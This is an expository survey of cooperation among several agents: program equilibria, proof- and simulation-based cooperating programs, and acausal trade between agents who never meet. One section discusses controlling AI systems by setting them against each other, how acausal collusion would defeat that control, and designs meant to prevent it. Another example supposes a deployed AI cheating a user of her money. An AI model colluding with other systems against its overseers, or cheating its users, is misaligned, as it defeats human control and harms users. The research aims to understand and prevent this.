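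The strict policy gives a TDT agent 2 + 4x² children on average, where x is the TDT agents' share of the population, and a DefectBot 2. If the two types start with equal shares, TDT agents average 3 children under this policy, when they could have had 3.5. If each generation entirely replaces the one before, their share rises to 60% and then to 72%. By the third generation they average about 4.1 children, and the average eventually approaches 6. As in Yudkowsky's proposal for Dai's game, the cooperators commit themselves to withdrawing cooperation when a defector is present, and here each has one fewer child every time they do so. The policy works by leaving DefectBots with fewer children, not by deterring them, since they can't respond to a threat.

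Douglas Knight, another LessWrong reader, pointed out that even short-sighted TDT agents might have reason to be strict. The number of children an agent has depends partly on whom it meets, which depends on how earlier TDT agents played. If TDT agents are lenient, half of the others in its population will be DefectBots and it will average 3.5 children. If they are strict, it will probably live among TDT agents and have nearly 6. An agent that follows a logical decision theory should take this into account. LaVictoire conceded that his simple calculation wasn't sufficient, though he was not sure that agents in the first round, who have no earlier generations to benefit from, would reason this way. TDT may also fail to support the strict policy here, because an agent already matched with one TDT agent and one DefectBot gets 3 children by cooperating and 2 by refusing. UDT is better suited to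 supporting the strict policy because it chooses a policy in advance.

None of this carries over easily to Dai's game. His players have no children, and the payoffs already measure what each player wants, so Dai isn't judging them by a goal they don't have. The TDT agents get 2.5 by cooperating and would get 1 by defecting, and being strict would gain them nothing in a later round. The same difficulty arises in LaVictoire's game when we consider a single place in a trio. If the other two members are short-sighted TDT agents, a DefectBot in that place has 8 children, while a TDT agent would have 6, even though children are what it wants.

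## Programs that read each other's code, with three or more players

LaVictoire's agents could read each other's code, but he stipulated what they would conclude from it. A program game makes this step explicit by having each player submit a program that receives the other programs' source code and outputs an action. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could gain by submitting a different one while the others kept theirs.

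*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a three-player dilemma in which each player either cooperates, giving 1 to every player including herself, or defects, keeping 2 for herself.

| Number cooperating | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | none present |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | none present | 2 |

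A player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the others do. So without access to each other's code, all three defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

### Checking for identical code

Three CliqueBots all cooperate in this dilemma, because each reads the other two programs and finds that they are copies of itself. A player who submits any other program makes the other two defect and gets at most 2, so no player has a reason to switch.

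Tennenholtz proved a much more general result, a type of folk theorem. The payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium in a program game are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some choice of strategies produces them, and individually rational if each player gets at least as much as she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff. In the three-player dilemma, the others can hold a player down to 2, so payoffs of 3 each qualify.

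In the proof, the players agree on a program for each of them, and each program compares the others' code with the agreed text. If all the code matches, each program carries out its part of the agreement. If one player's code differs, the rest do whatever hurts that player most. A third player causes no difficulty because every program identifies the same player as the one whose code differs.

This method is weak because it depends on the programs' exact text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that two CliqueBots would defect on each other if their programmers had used different schemes for encoding programs as numbers. The problem gets worse with more players. If each programmer independently picks one of two equally good ways to write the program, two players match half the time, three all match a quarter of the time, and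 ten all match once in 512 times. A programmer could add a list of acceptable variants, but she would then have to work out in advance whom to trust, which the program was supposed to do.

### Proving that the others will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues designed a program, FairBot, that decides whether to cooperate by searching for a proof, in a standard axiom system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

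When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this rule, but Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate. By this theorem, if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. This conditional can be proved from their code alone, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both cooperate, and they do.

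The argument also works for more than two programs. If each of three programs cooperates when it can prove that the other two do, a proof that all three cooperate would make all three cooperate, and Löb's theorem applies as before. The programs can be written in different languages and can even use different axioms. They also don't need unlimited time, since Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can search only for proofs up to a certain length.

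In 2023 Andrew Critch published a simpler method for groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, using a lemma by James Payor. Call a group trustworthy if it will in fact cooperate whenever it can prove that it will. Each member follows the rule of cooperating if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* puts the proof into words, roughly as follows:

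1. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because it cooperates in any case.
2. So if the group can prove that it will cooperate, it can also prove that it is trustworthy.
3. Under the members' rule, a group that can prove it is trustworthy cooperates.
4. Putting the last two steps together, a group that can prove it will cooperate does cooperate. It is therefore trustworthy.
5. The members can follow this reasoning themselves, so they can prove that the group is trustworthy.
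6. Under their rule, they all cooperate.

This takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem. The three-FairBot method also works, but each member must reason about the second's reasoning about the third, and the proof is longer.

A consistent system of this kind can never prove that a statement has no proof in it, so a member that meets a DefectBot avoids a loophole that worried a commenter on Critch's post. If the member could prove that no proof of the group's cooperation exists, the group would count as trustworthy only because the condition never arises, and the member would cooperate without getting cooperation in return. In practice, it is harder to say how well the method works when members can search only for short proofs. The discussion under the post contains a conjecture about this but no worked-out proof.

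The newest formal work, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), verifies proof-based cooperation with the proof-checking software Lean, but still covers only two players, for simplicity.

Even in a two-player game, though, a third program can matter without taking part. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get more. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. They also showed that a program that acts only on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot unless it considers how the opponent would treat some other program.

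### Unanimity and threshold rules

The group methods described so far all use a unanimity rule, under which nobody cooperates unless everybody does. If one player submits a DefectBot, there is no sound proof that everyone cooperates, so everyone defects. In the same dilemma with ten players, each of k cooperators gets k and each defector gets k + 2. Ten conditional cooperators get 10 each, but replacing one of them with a DefectBot leaves all ten players with 2.

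This severity makes unanimity an equilibrium. A player who submits a DefectBot can expect 2 instead of 10, so she has nothing to gain by it. But someone might submit one by mistake, or because she wants something other than these payoffs. If each player independently has a 1% chance of doing so, a group of ten cooperates about 90% of the time and a group of a hundred only about 37%.

The obvious remedy is a looser rule, such as cooperating if at least nine of the ten players cooperate. The logic still works, because if nine programs follow this rule, a proof that all nine cooperate would make them cooperate. One DefectBot no longer does much harm, since the nine cooperators get 9 each, but the DefectBot gets 11.

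A player who expects nine others to submit the looser program therefore gets 10 by joining them and 11 by submitting a DefectBot. Once one player submits a DefectBot, the other nine have no reason to do the same, because each is needed to reach the threshold and would get 2 by switching. The table lists the equilibria in which some players cooperate, for several thresholds.

| Cooperators required | Each cooperator gets | Free-riders | Each free-rider gets |
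|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | none present |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

In each case the number who cooperate falls to the threshold. The rule allows for accidental defection, but someone uses up that allowance by defecting on purpose. A single accident then ends all cooperation, as it would under unanimity. A looser rule still helps if the DefectBots really are accidents or if the players can't choose their programs, but it fails when players know the rule and choose freely.

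A program like PrudentBot would make the same calculation, checking whether the others would still cooperate if a DefectBot took its place. They wouldn't if they require unanimous cooperation, so the program cooperates. It defects if the others require less than unanimity and more players than necessary are cooperating, because they would then cooperate even with a DefectBot in its place.

Free-riding is possible here because a defection hurts everyone equally. If the others could penalize the free-rider alone, they could keep a loose rule and still make defecting unprofitable. But they would need to know who defected first, which is difficult for programs that simulate each other.

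### What goes wrong when each program simulates two others

Proofs about a program as opaque as a large neural network may be infeasible, but running the program is much easier. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists simulation as a third family of strategies, after identity checks and proofs. However, if two programs each start by simulating the other, neither ever finishes.

Caspar Oesterheld published a solution in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, but eventually one of them cooperates outright, and then every program above it in the chain cooperates too. Each run starts 1 − ε further runs on average, so the chain averages 1/ε runs, including the first, which is finite for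 any positive ε. If ε is 0.1, the average is ten runs.

Now suppose there are three players and each program simulates both of the others. Each call makes 2(1 − ε) further calls on average, each of those makes 2(1 − ε) more, and the expected total is

1 + 2(1 − ε) + 4(1 − ε)² + …

This sum is finite only if 2(1 − ε) is less than 1, so ε must be above 1/2. The sum is then 1/(2ε − 1). Cooper and colleagues do the same calculation and find an infinite expected running time whenever ε is 1/2 or less. With n players, each call makes (n − 1)(1 − ε) more calls on average, so ε must exceed (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 8/9 for ten players.

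If ε is below 1/2, the programs may never finish. Let h be the probability that a call finishes. It finishes at once with probability ε, and otherwise only if both of its simulations finish, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and h is the smaller one. When ε is 0.1, the programs finish only one time in nine. When ε is exactly 1/2, they are certain to finish, but the expected time is infinite.

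Raising ε above 1/2 makes the programs cooperate too often to deter defection in the three-player dilemma. Suppose that each program defects if either of its simulations defects. A DefectBot gains 1 by defecting, but each of the other two programs defects with probability 1 − ε, which lowers the DefectBot's payoff by 2(1 − ε) in total. Defecting therefore leaves it worse off only if ε is below 1/2, so no value of ε both deters defection and keeps the running time finite. Some values do both when the gains from cooperation are larger. In LaVictoire's game, where each cooperator gives 3 to each of the other players and a defector keeps 2, these are the values between 1/2 and 2/3.

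Each program can instead simulate just one other player, picked at random, and do the same as that player. This takes less computation because the chain of simulations has no branches, so it averages 1/ε runs again. Suppose player 1 always defects, and let p be the probability that each of the others does. Player 2 simulates player 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2 and copies its defection. With the same probability it simulates player 3, who defects with probability p. Solving for p gives (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). By defecting, player 1 gains 1 and loses 2p on average, so it does no better than by cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/3. With ε at 0.1, player 1 gets about 2.36 by defecting, instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

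This works because the only punishment is to defect, which harms everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues constructed a game in which this punishment isn't enough. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to all three players, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 is a kind of judge, who can do nothing, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 from player 3 to player 2. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and the judge does nothing, each player gets 6.

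By defecting, player 2 gains 8 but loses the 3 that his own cooperation would have given him, for a net gain of 5. The judge can take 3 from him, and player 3 can reduce his payoff by another 3 by defecting in response. Neither punishment alone outweighs his gain, but together they take away 6. Suppose the judge simulates one player at random and sees player 3 defect. Player 3 may be defecting unprovoked or punishing player 2. If player 3 is punishing player 2 and the judge fines player 3, player 2 gains 3 instead of losing 3.

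Simulating the two unequally doesn't help. The judge can deter player 2 only if the probability of simulating him exceeds the probability of simulating player 3 by at least two thirds. Deterring player 3 requires a bias the other way, so the judge can't deter both. Cooper and colleagues conclude that no version of Oesterheld's program can sustain full cooperation in this game.

### Choosing a depth before simulating

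Cooper and colleagues' own program avoids the explosion by fixing the simulation depth before it simulates anyone. It starts with a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, and gives them the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front. Their counts are therefore lower, so the nesting has to end.

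For example, let ε be 0.1 and let the sequence begin 0.42, 0.77, 0.31, 0.05. The count is three. The program first simulates everyone with a sequence that starts at 0.05, and they act immediately. It then simulates them with a sequence that starts at 0.31, so they act after looking at one earlier round, and then with one that starts at 0.77, so they look at two. Finally, it chooses its own action based on all three simulated rounds.

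The result resembles a repeated game among the same players, with a chance ε of stopping after each round. A simulated program can't determine how many rounds come after its own, so it can't defect only in the last one. The history covers every player in every round, so the judge can look up who defected first.

The simulations still multiply if each program runs all of its own from scratch. With three players, a program whose count is nine sets off 4⁹, or 262,144, runs, including the first. Nearly all of these are duplicates, because there are only three different simulations for each of the nine earlier rounds. A program that stores its results therefore needs only 28 runs. Cooper and colleagues prove that with storage the expected running time is finite however small ε is, and grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε.

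### What shared randomness adds

The programs halt whether they all share one random sequence or each draws its own. The two cases differ in which outcomes the programs can sustain.

With a common sequence, all the programs have the same count and reconstruct the same history, so they all detect any defection in it at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case: for any number of players, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold her down to, including payoffs that require the players to randomise jointly. The programs also have to guard against a player who uses a private coin toss to decide whether to defect. A simulation therefore returns a special marker instead of an action if the simulated program consulted private random numbers, and the others can punish that as well.

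When each program draws its own sequence, the same result holds for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The judge's game is of this type. If player 2 defects with probability q, each of the others notices with probability at least q(1 − ε), so on average he gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6. The judge and player 3 may catch him on different occasions, but this doesn't change his average payoff because their punishments add up.

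In other games, punishments work only if players carry them out together. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects gets 14, and the others get nothing unless they defect too. At most two pirates can get away with gold, and lower-numbered pirates have priority. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three pirates get 9 each, whatever the third does. A single lawyer doesn't help against a defector, because the pirate who hired him has no gold left to pay him.

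With shared randomness, the pirates can cooperate. If pirate 1 defects in the simulated history, the other two both learn of it and hire lawyers, and she gets 9 instead of 10.

Without it, pirate 1 can exploit the fact that the others act separately. Her program reads the number just after the one that sets its count, and defects if that number is below 3/4. When pirate 2's program simulates hers, it uses its own sequence and removes numbers only from the front, so the number her program reads is the same in every round. Pirate 2 therefore sees her defect in every round or in none. Pirates 2 and 3 each catch her with probability 3/4, independently. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and she then gets 9. The rest of the time she averages 13, since she gets 14 when she defects and 10 when she doesn't. Her overall average is 10.75, so cooperation isn't an equilibrium. If the others respond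 by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66.

A cleverer program would not fix this. Cooper and colleagues considered all programs that use the others' code only by running it, with a mild condition that prevents them from running forever as a punishment. Every such program has a maximum simulation depth, which varies with its random numbers. A pirate can defect only when her own depth is large, and another pirate will notice only if his is even larger.

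Suppose pirate 1 picks the greatest depth that she reaches at least three quarters of the time, and defects whenever she gets that far. To deter her, pirate 2 must reach at least one step deeper three quarters of the time. But he could then defect in the same way, and to deter him she would have to go deeper still, just as often. She can't, because she already picked the greatest depth that she reaches that often. So without shared randomness, no set of these programs can keep all three pirates cooperating. Programs that check for identical code can, but they are brittle, which is the problem simulation was meant to solve.

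This impossibility proof needs the third pirate because punishing one defector takes two lawyers. For two players, Cooper and colleagues showed that their general limit doesn't rule out a class of efficient outcomes, but they don't know whether programs can achieve all of them.

With many players, it can also matter which program simulates further. In another of their examples, a government is tempted to become a dictatorship, and each of its 99 citizens is tempted to evade taxes. Only a tax strike by all the citizens can punish a dictatorship. To deter a citizen who evades very rarely, the government has to simulate further than the citizens. But to deter the government, some citizen has to simulate further than the government. These requirements conflict if every program has a fixed chance of stopping at each step. Other ways of randomly choosing the simulation depth might satisfy both.

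Players who lack a common random sequence might be able to make one. Each could put a random string of digits into her program, and the programs could combine the strings. No player can bias the result if the others choose their strings at random. But a finite string sets a maximum depth, and a program that could detect it was at that depth could defect, because nobody would be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this too hard to exploit, and leave the details for later work. The method also requires access to the code, because agents who only reason about what the others are probably like, as in most stories of acausal trade, can't work out a string that someone else chose at random.

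### When the power to simulate does harm

The programs discussed so far could all run each other for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games where only one of two players can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it isn't, the company takes her $100,000 and the whole $50,000 profit. Without simulation, Alice leaves her money in the bank.

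If she can pay $7,000 to test the AI first, then in one equilibrium the company cheats 7% of the time and she tests the AI five times in six. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. A small change in the price of testing changes how often the company cheats but not how often she tests, because she has to test just often enough to leave the company indifferent between honesty and cheating.

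But the power to simulate can also hurt the player who has it. In the game below, each pair lists the simulator's payoff first.

| | Other player picks Left | Other player picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator picks Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator picks Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player picks Left, which is better for him whatever the simulator does. She therefore picks Down and gets 2, while he gets 1. If he is sure that she will simulate him, he can pick Right, knowing that she will find out and answer with Up. He then gets 2 and she gets 1. This illustrates Baumann's point that the better predictor may be at a disadvantage. In other games simulation leaves both players worse off, for instance where they can cooperate only if the simulated player can keep something private.

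Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes her best response to what she finds. If she could bind herself to pick Down regardless, he would go back to Left and she would get her 2. Cooperators in a group have the same weakness if they adapt to whatever they read. In the ten-player dilemma, a program that cooperates whenever at least two others will is making its best response, since 3 is better than 2. Seven players who know this can submit DefectBots and get 5 each. They can't exploit a program that cooperates only if everyone else does, provided they know about it before they choose.

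## Acausal trade among many agents

Players who can read each other's programs at least know who else is playing, but in most discussions of acausal trade, agents have to guess which other agents exist, what they want and what they would do in return for help.

### Rooms whose occupants never meet

Stuart Armstrong analysed this situation in a series of blog posts, *Acausal trade* (2017). He imagines N rooms, each of which may contain an agent. An agent acts only in its own room and has its own utility function, a numerical measure of how well things go by its values. It can give up some of its own utility to raise another agent's, for example by making things the other would like to exist. The agents never interact, and each may be unsure how many rooms there are, who is in them and what they want.

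Suppose an agent must give up x²/2 of its own utility to raise another's by x. The first small increase takes almost no sacrifice, and each further one takes more. If two agents both certainly exist and reason alike, each can treat its own choice of x as settling the other's, so each gains x − x²/2. This gain is greatest, at 1/2, when x is 1 and each agent gives up 1/2 to receive 1.

Now suppose each thinks that the other exists only with probability q. It gives up x²/2 for certain but receives x only if the other exists, so its expected gain is qx − x²/2. This is largest when x is q, which gives an expected gain of q²/2. When q is 1/2, the expected gain is 1/8, a quarter of what it would be if the partner were certain to exist. Armstrong calls this a double decrease, because a partner that may not exist is less likely to give anything and also has reason to give less. The agents are right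 to give less, because if each went on giving 1 when q is 1/2, it would give up 1/2 to receive 1/2 on average, and gain nothing.

With three agents who certainly exist, each can give 1 to both of the others. Each loses 1 by giving and receives 2, so it gains 1 overall. With N possible agents, each expects to gain (N − 1)q²/2, where q is the chance that any given agent exists, so having many possible partners can make up for doubt about whether each one exists. An agent with 100 possible partners, each with a one in ten chance of existing, expects to gain 1/2, the same as it would from one partner who certainly exists. Armstrong concluded that the obstacles to acausal trade are mostly practical, and that a lot of it might happen anyway if the number of possible agents is high enough.

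This calculation assumes that each gift requires a separate sacrifice, but one act can sometimes benefit several agents. If one agent likes staples and another likes green things, a third can please both by making green staples. Suppose an agent can raise each other agent's utility by x by giving up x²/2 of its own in total. Three agents should then each choose an x of 2, giving up 2, receiving 4 and gaining 2 overall. If one of them turns out not to exist, and the other two know it, they are back to gaining 1/2 each, three quarters less than with three agents.

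The double decrease depends on the deal being judged by an agent that already knows of its own existence. Another post in *Acausal trade* considers agreements that representatives of each set of values might make before anyone knows who will exist. If both agents are equally likely to exist, the representatives would have each existing agent give 1, however small q is. Each set of values then expects to receive q and give up q/2, for a net gain of q/2, which shrinks only in proportion to q. But an agent that finds itself in a room must give up 1/2 for certain and expects only q in return, so it loses by keeping the agreement whenever q is below 1/2.

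An updateless agent might keep a universal agreement anyway. Armstrong thinks the case for such agreements only superficially resembles the case for logical decision theories. He sets them aside because he thinks an agent owes nothing to values it might have had but doesn't. He also doubts that agents could agree on how likely each set of values was in the first place.

### Trade networks

An agent need not trade with everyone, and Armstrong expects some values to attract far more partners than others. Popular values attract more partners because more agents can offer something in return, and simple values do because strangers can guess them more easily. Values that agents in other rooms can serve also attract more partners. For example, an agent that wants as many happy people as possible is easy to trade with, because agents in any room can add some, but one that wants a high average level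 of happiness is nearly impossible to trade with, because extra people elsewhere may lower the average.

Compatible values don't always sort agents into separate groups, either. An agent that likes staples can trade easily with one that likes green and with one that likes blue, but those two want different colours for the same objects. If two agents' values are directly opposed, for example because one wants more green in the world and the other wants less, they may have only restraint to offer each other.

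Agents' beliefs can limit acausal trade even when their values are compatible. Suppose A is certain that B exists, but B thinks there is only a 10% chance that A does. If each gives as much as its own belief would justify if the other were equally confident, A gives up 1/2 to provide B with a benefit of 1, while B provides A with a benefit of only 0.1. A would lose 0.4 overall, so it has to offer less. B's doubt limits what A can get, and A cannot reassure B.

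Agents may also disagree about what counts as a fair exchange. Armstrong thinks agents who accept the widest range of terms will join the largest networks, but will probably gain less from each partner. He thinks agents may belong to several networks for different reasons, but the double decrease, or threats between networks, might make it almost always better to belong to just one. In the model with separate costs, ten agents who certainly exist gain 4.5 each in a single network, but only 2 each in two networks of five. If a single act can serve everyone, splitting into two networks of five reduces each agent's gain from 40.5 to 8.

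### When any two can deal without the third

A larger network produces more to share, but it is stable only if no members would do better by leaving. Suppose A, B and C each want a certain kind of monument to exist in at least two rooms, but don't care about a third copy. Any two of them can gain a total of 1 by building one monument each, and can divide this gain as they like by choosing whose preferred features to include. All three together can also gain a total of only 1.

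To keep A and B from dealing on their own, their shares must add up to at least 1. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. Adding up the three requirements counts each agent twice, so the three shares must total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by dealing only among its own members, so here the core is empty.

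The third agent can therefore break up any deal between the other two by making one of them a better offer. If A and B agree to take half each, C can offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4. B, left with nothing, can then offer C 0.5 and keep 0.5, after which A can offer B 0.6. An equal division among all three is also unstable, because any two agents can exclude the other and take half each instead of a third.

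The difficulty arises because the third agent adds too little. If each pair can secure a total of w and all three together can secure 1, a stable division exists only when w is at most 2/3. Armstrong's rooms with separate costs meet this condition. Two agents gain a total of 1 and three gain 3, so w is 1/3 and nobody has a reason to leave an equal division.

Agents in separate rooms can't make counter-offers, but they can predict them. This may not help, because A has to predict which partner B will choose while B is predicting which partners A and C will choose. Suppose each agent picks one of the others at random, and a deal goes ahead only if two agents pick each other. A deal then happens three times in four, and each agent expects a gain of 1/4. In the remaining cases, A picks B, B picks C and C picks A, or the reverse, and nobody gains anything.

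Correlated agents have a reason to stay together. If A, B and C reason alike and nothing distinguishes them, A can't decide to drop one partner while assuming that the others will do nothing. The same reasoning would lead all three to look for a partner, and they would average 1/4 instead of the 1/3 they get from sharing equally. This protection disappears if something singles out a pair. For example, if A and B are in blue rooms, C is in a red one, and all three know it, they can all follow the rule "deal with the agent whose room matches yours", which gives A and B a half each and C nothing.

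### Deals that harm someone outside them

In the monument game, C missed a chance to gain but lost nothing else. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example in which a deal between two agents leaves a third much worse off. A and B can each pursue their own aims, serve a goal they share, or serve a compromise that also suits C. C's only useful option is to serve itself.

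| What A and B both do | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue separate aims | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Serve their shared goal | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Serve the wider compromise | 6 | 6 | 17 |

C benefits when A and B pursue their separate aims, though neither does so for C's sake. If A and B trade with each other, each gains 3 and C loses 10.

In Treutlein's game, C has nothing to offer A and B. Suppose instead that C can raise either agent's utility by x by giving up x²/2 of its own, as in Armstrong's rooms. To persuade A and B to drop their deal, C has to give each of them slightly more than 3. C then gives up a little over 9 in total but avoids losing 10 from the deal, so it comes out slightly ahead. But A and B can't see whether C exists. If they think there is a 90% chance that it does, C has to promise each of them more than 3.33 to make up for the risk that it doesn't. C would then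 give up over 11, so it would do better to let the deal stand. The offer benefits C only if A and B are at least about 95% sure that C exists.

C would do better to compensate A and B for choosing the wider compromise over their private deal. A and B lose only 2 each by choosing it, while C gains 12. Giving each of them 2 leaves C with 13, and giving slightly more would make A and B strictly prefer the compromise. C can do this as long as A and B think C has at least a 58% chance of existing. C is still worse off than with the 15 it had when A and B weren't trading at all.

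A and B's deal isn't a threat by Elhauge's test, because they would make it even if C couldn't pay them to stop. But if they come to expect such payments, they have a motive to plan harmful deals they wouldn't otherwise want. C might then prefer a policy of never paying, and would have to tell the two kinds of deal apart.

### Building agents that refuse every deal

An outsider who designs one of the traders can also protect itself by making that trader refuse all acausal deals. *Acausal trade barriers* describes how a designer might do this. Armstrong was interested in controlling AI systems by setting them against each other, which would fail if the systems cooperated acausally.

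In a two-agent example, Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. Each can make either one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values. They have no contact but reason identically, so both choose to make what the other values, and each gets ten of the item it values instead of one.

Let X be the event that someone switches Clippy on, which is almost certain. The designer now changes Clippy's utility to the number of paperclips minus the number there would be on average if X had not happened. The designer changes Stapley's utility in the same way.

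If both agents help, Clippy's new utility is about 0, because Stapley would have made the same ten paperclips if nobody had switched Clippy on. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is missing. If each agent serves itself, Clippy's utility is 1, because there is one paperclip and there would have been none without Clippy. Both agents now prefer to serve themselves. A commenter on the post said that an agent with the new utility cares about its own impact on the number of paperclips and no longer about the number itself.

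In a population of many agents, the designer can end trade without changing all of them. An unmodified agent that helps gets 10 if its partner is also unmodified, and otherwise nothing. It gets 1 by serving itself. Once fewer than one in ten of its possible partners are unmodified, it does better to serve itself, so trade ends even among the unmodified agents.

The method works only if the agents stay out of contact. In *"Fully" acausal trade* (2019), Armstrong says the method succeeds when the other agent is in another universe but fails when that agent is in the next room, where the two will interact after they have chosen. The example suggests that contact makes the method fail because Stapley could then find out that Clippy was never switched on. If Stapley made no paperclips in that case, Clippy would have nothing to subtract.

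Making the system a CDT agent isn't enough to prevent collusion either. If its potential partner follows FDT and both would benefit from colluding, the partner can commit to its half of the arrangement, and a CDT agent that predicts this will do the other half because that is its best response. Armstrong later designed an agent to resist this. It works out how others would act if it were going to take a fixed default action, then makes its best response to that. Offers that depend on its doing something else therefore don't affect it. He warned that this is a bad decision theory in general, since such an agent defects against its own copy and would want to build a successor that reasons differently.

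### Serving everyone's values at once

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposes that an agent should avoid the problem of choosing partners by serving a compromise among the values of everyone who reasons as it does, wherever they are. He calls this multiverse-wide superrationality, after Douglas Hofstadter's term for cooperating on the grounds that others who reason the same way will cooperate too. Later writers, including Treutlein, call the proposal evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

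Oesterheld starts from a game of Hofstadter's with 20 players who can't communicate. A player who cooperates gives $2 to each of the other 19, and one who defects gives herself $5. If all cooperate, they get $38 each, and if all defect, they get $5 each. Cooperation can pay even if a player's choice is correlated with only some of the others' choices. If just three of them will do whatever she does, cooperating brings her $6 from them, which is more than the $5 she gives up.

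He argues that people may be in a similar position on a much larger scale. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents who reason as we do but whom we can never affect. Some of them care about what happens here, as some people care about what happens there. Suppose someone who wants only to reduce suffering has already done so much that further effort would achieve just 1 more unit of good by her values. The same effort could achieve 100 units by the values of distant agents who care about art and discovery. One of those agents may already have plenty of art around her, along with a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two think alike, each has reason to promote what the other values.

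Oesterheld argues that, to get the full benefit, all the cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. If they use different weights, they miss opportunities for gains. Suppose an agent in one room could produce 3 more units of what B values by giving up 1 unit of what A values, while an agent in another room could exchange the two one for one. If the first agent makes that exchange and the second gives up 2 units of what B values to produce 2 units of what A values, both sets of values come out 1 unit ahead. If both agents maximise the same sum, they have already made every exchange of this kind.

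The proposal also allows for cooperation when no two agents could trade with each other. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. Helping gives the recipient 3 units of value and takes 1 from the helper, so if all three help, each gains 2. Oesterheld concludes that superrational agents should help those who can't help them in return, because doing so makes it more likely that someone else will help them without being helped in return.

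The value of acausal trade to an agent depends on what it believes about the others. In a large world, the agents who share its values also matter, because if it compromises, they do too. Treutlein's condition for a worthwhile trade therefore compares what agents with other values would contribute with what agents with one's own values would give up, weighting both by how common one thinks they are. Suppose there are two types of agent, and each type thinks that a fraction f of the others belong to the opposite type. If giving x loses the giver x²/2, as Armstrong assumes, then compromising on a gift of x gains an average of fx − (1 − f)x²/2 from each other agent. When f is a half, the best gift is 1 and the gain is 1/4. When f is a quarter, the best gift is 1/3 and the gain is 1/24. Treutlein finds that the gain falls roughly quadratically as the other type becomes rarer if the returns to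 resources follow a square root, and more slowly if they are logarithmic.

### Which compromise, and who would leave it

Oesterheld wants the weights to give all superrational agents equal gains, but agents who can't communicate have to arrive at the same weights separately. Treutlein analyzes the coordination problem using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs under which each agent's action has the best expected result, given what that action indicates about everyone else's. He proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than acting independently can be a dependency equilibrium. There are usually many such outcomes, so the agents need a reason beyond the correlation between them to expect a particular one.

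Agents could put all their utility functions on a common scale, for instance by giving them equal variance, and then add them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise, so they would have no reason to take part. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over the default outcome. This solution follows from a few simple principles, so agents who have never met might each settle on it.

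The Nash bargaining solution doesn't prevent smaller groups from leaving, however. In another of Treutlein's examples, agents A, B and C get 3 each without a deal. A and B can serve C's values efficiently, but C can do very little for theirs. The Nash bargaining solution gives A and B 4.33 each and C 5.67. If A and B deal only with each other, they get 5 each and C stays at 3. A and B therefore do better without C, even though all three agents gain more from the larger agreement than from no deal.

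Whether A and B would leave depends on how they reason. An agent who thought it equally likely to end up as A, B or C would prefer the larger agreement, which averages 4.78, to the smaller one, which averages 4.33. Oesterheld's argument about helping those who can't reciprocate also favours keeping C, if A and B depend on stronger agents who might leave them out for the same reason. But if A and B are sure of their positions and don't depend on stronger agents, neither argument gives them a reason to stay.

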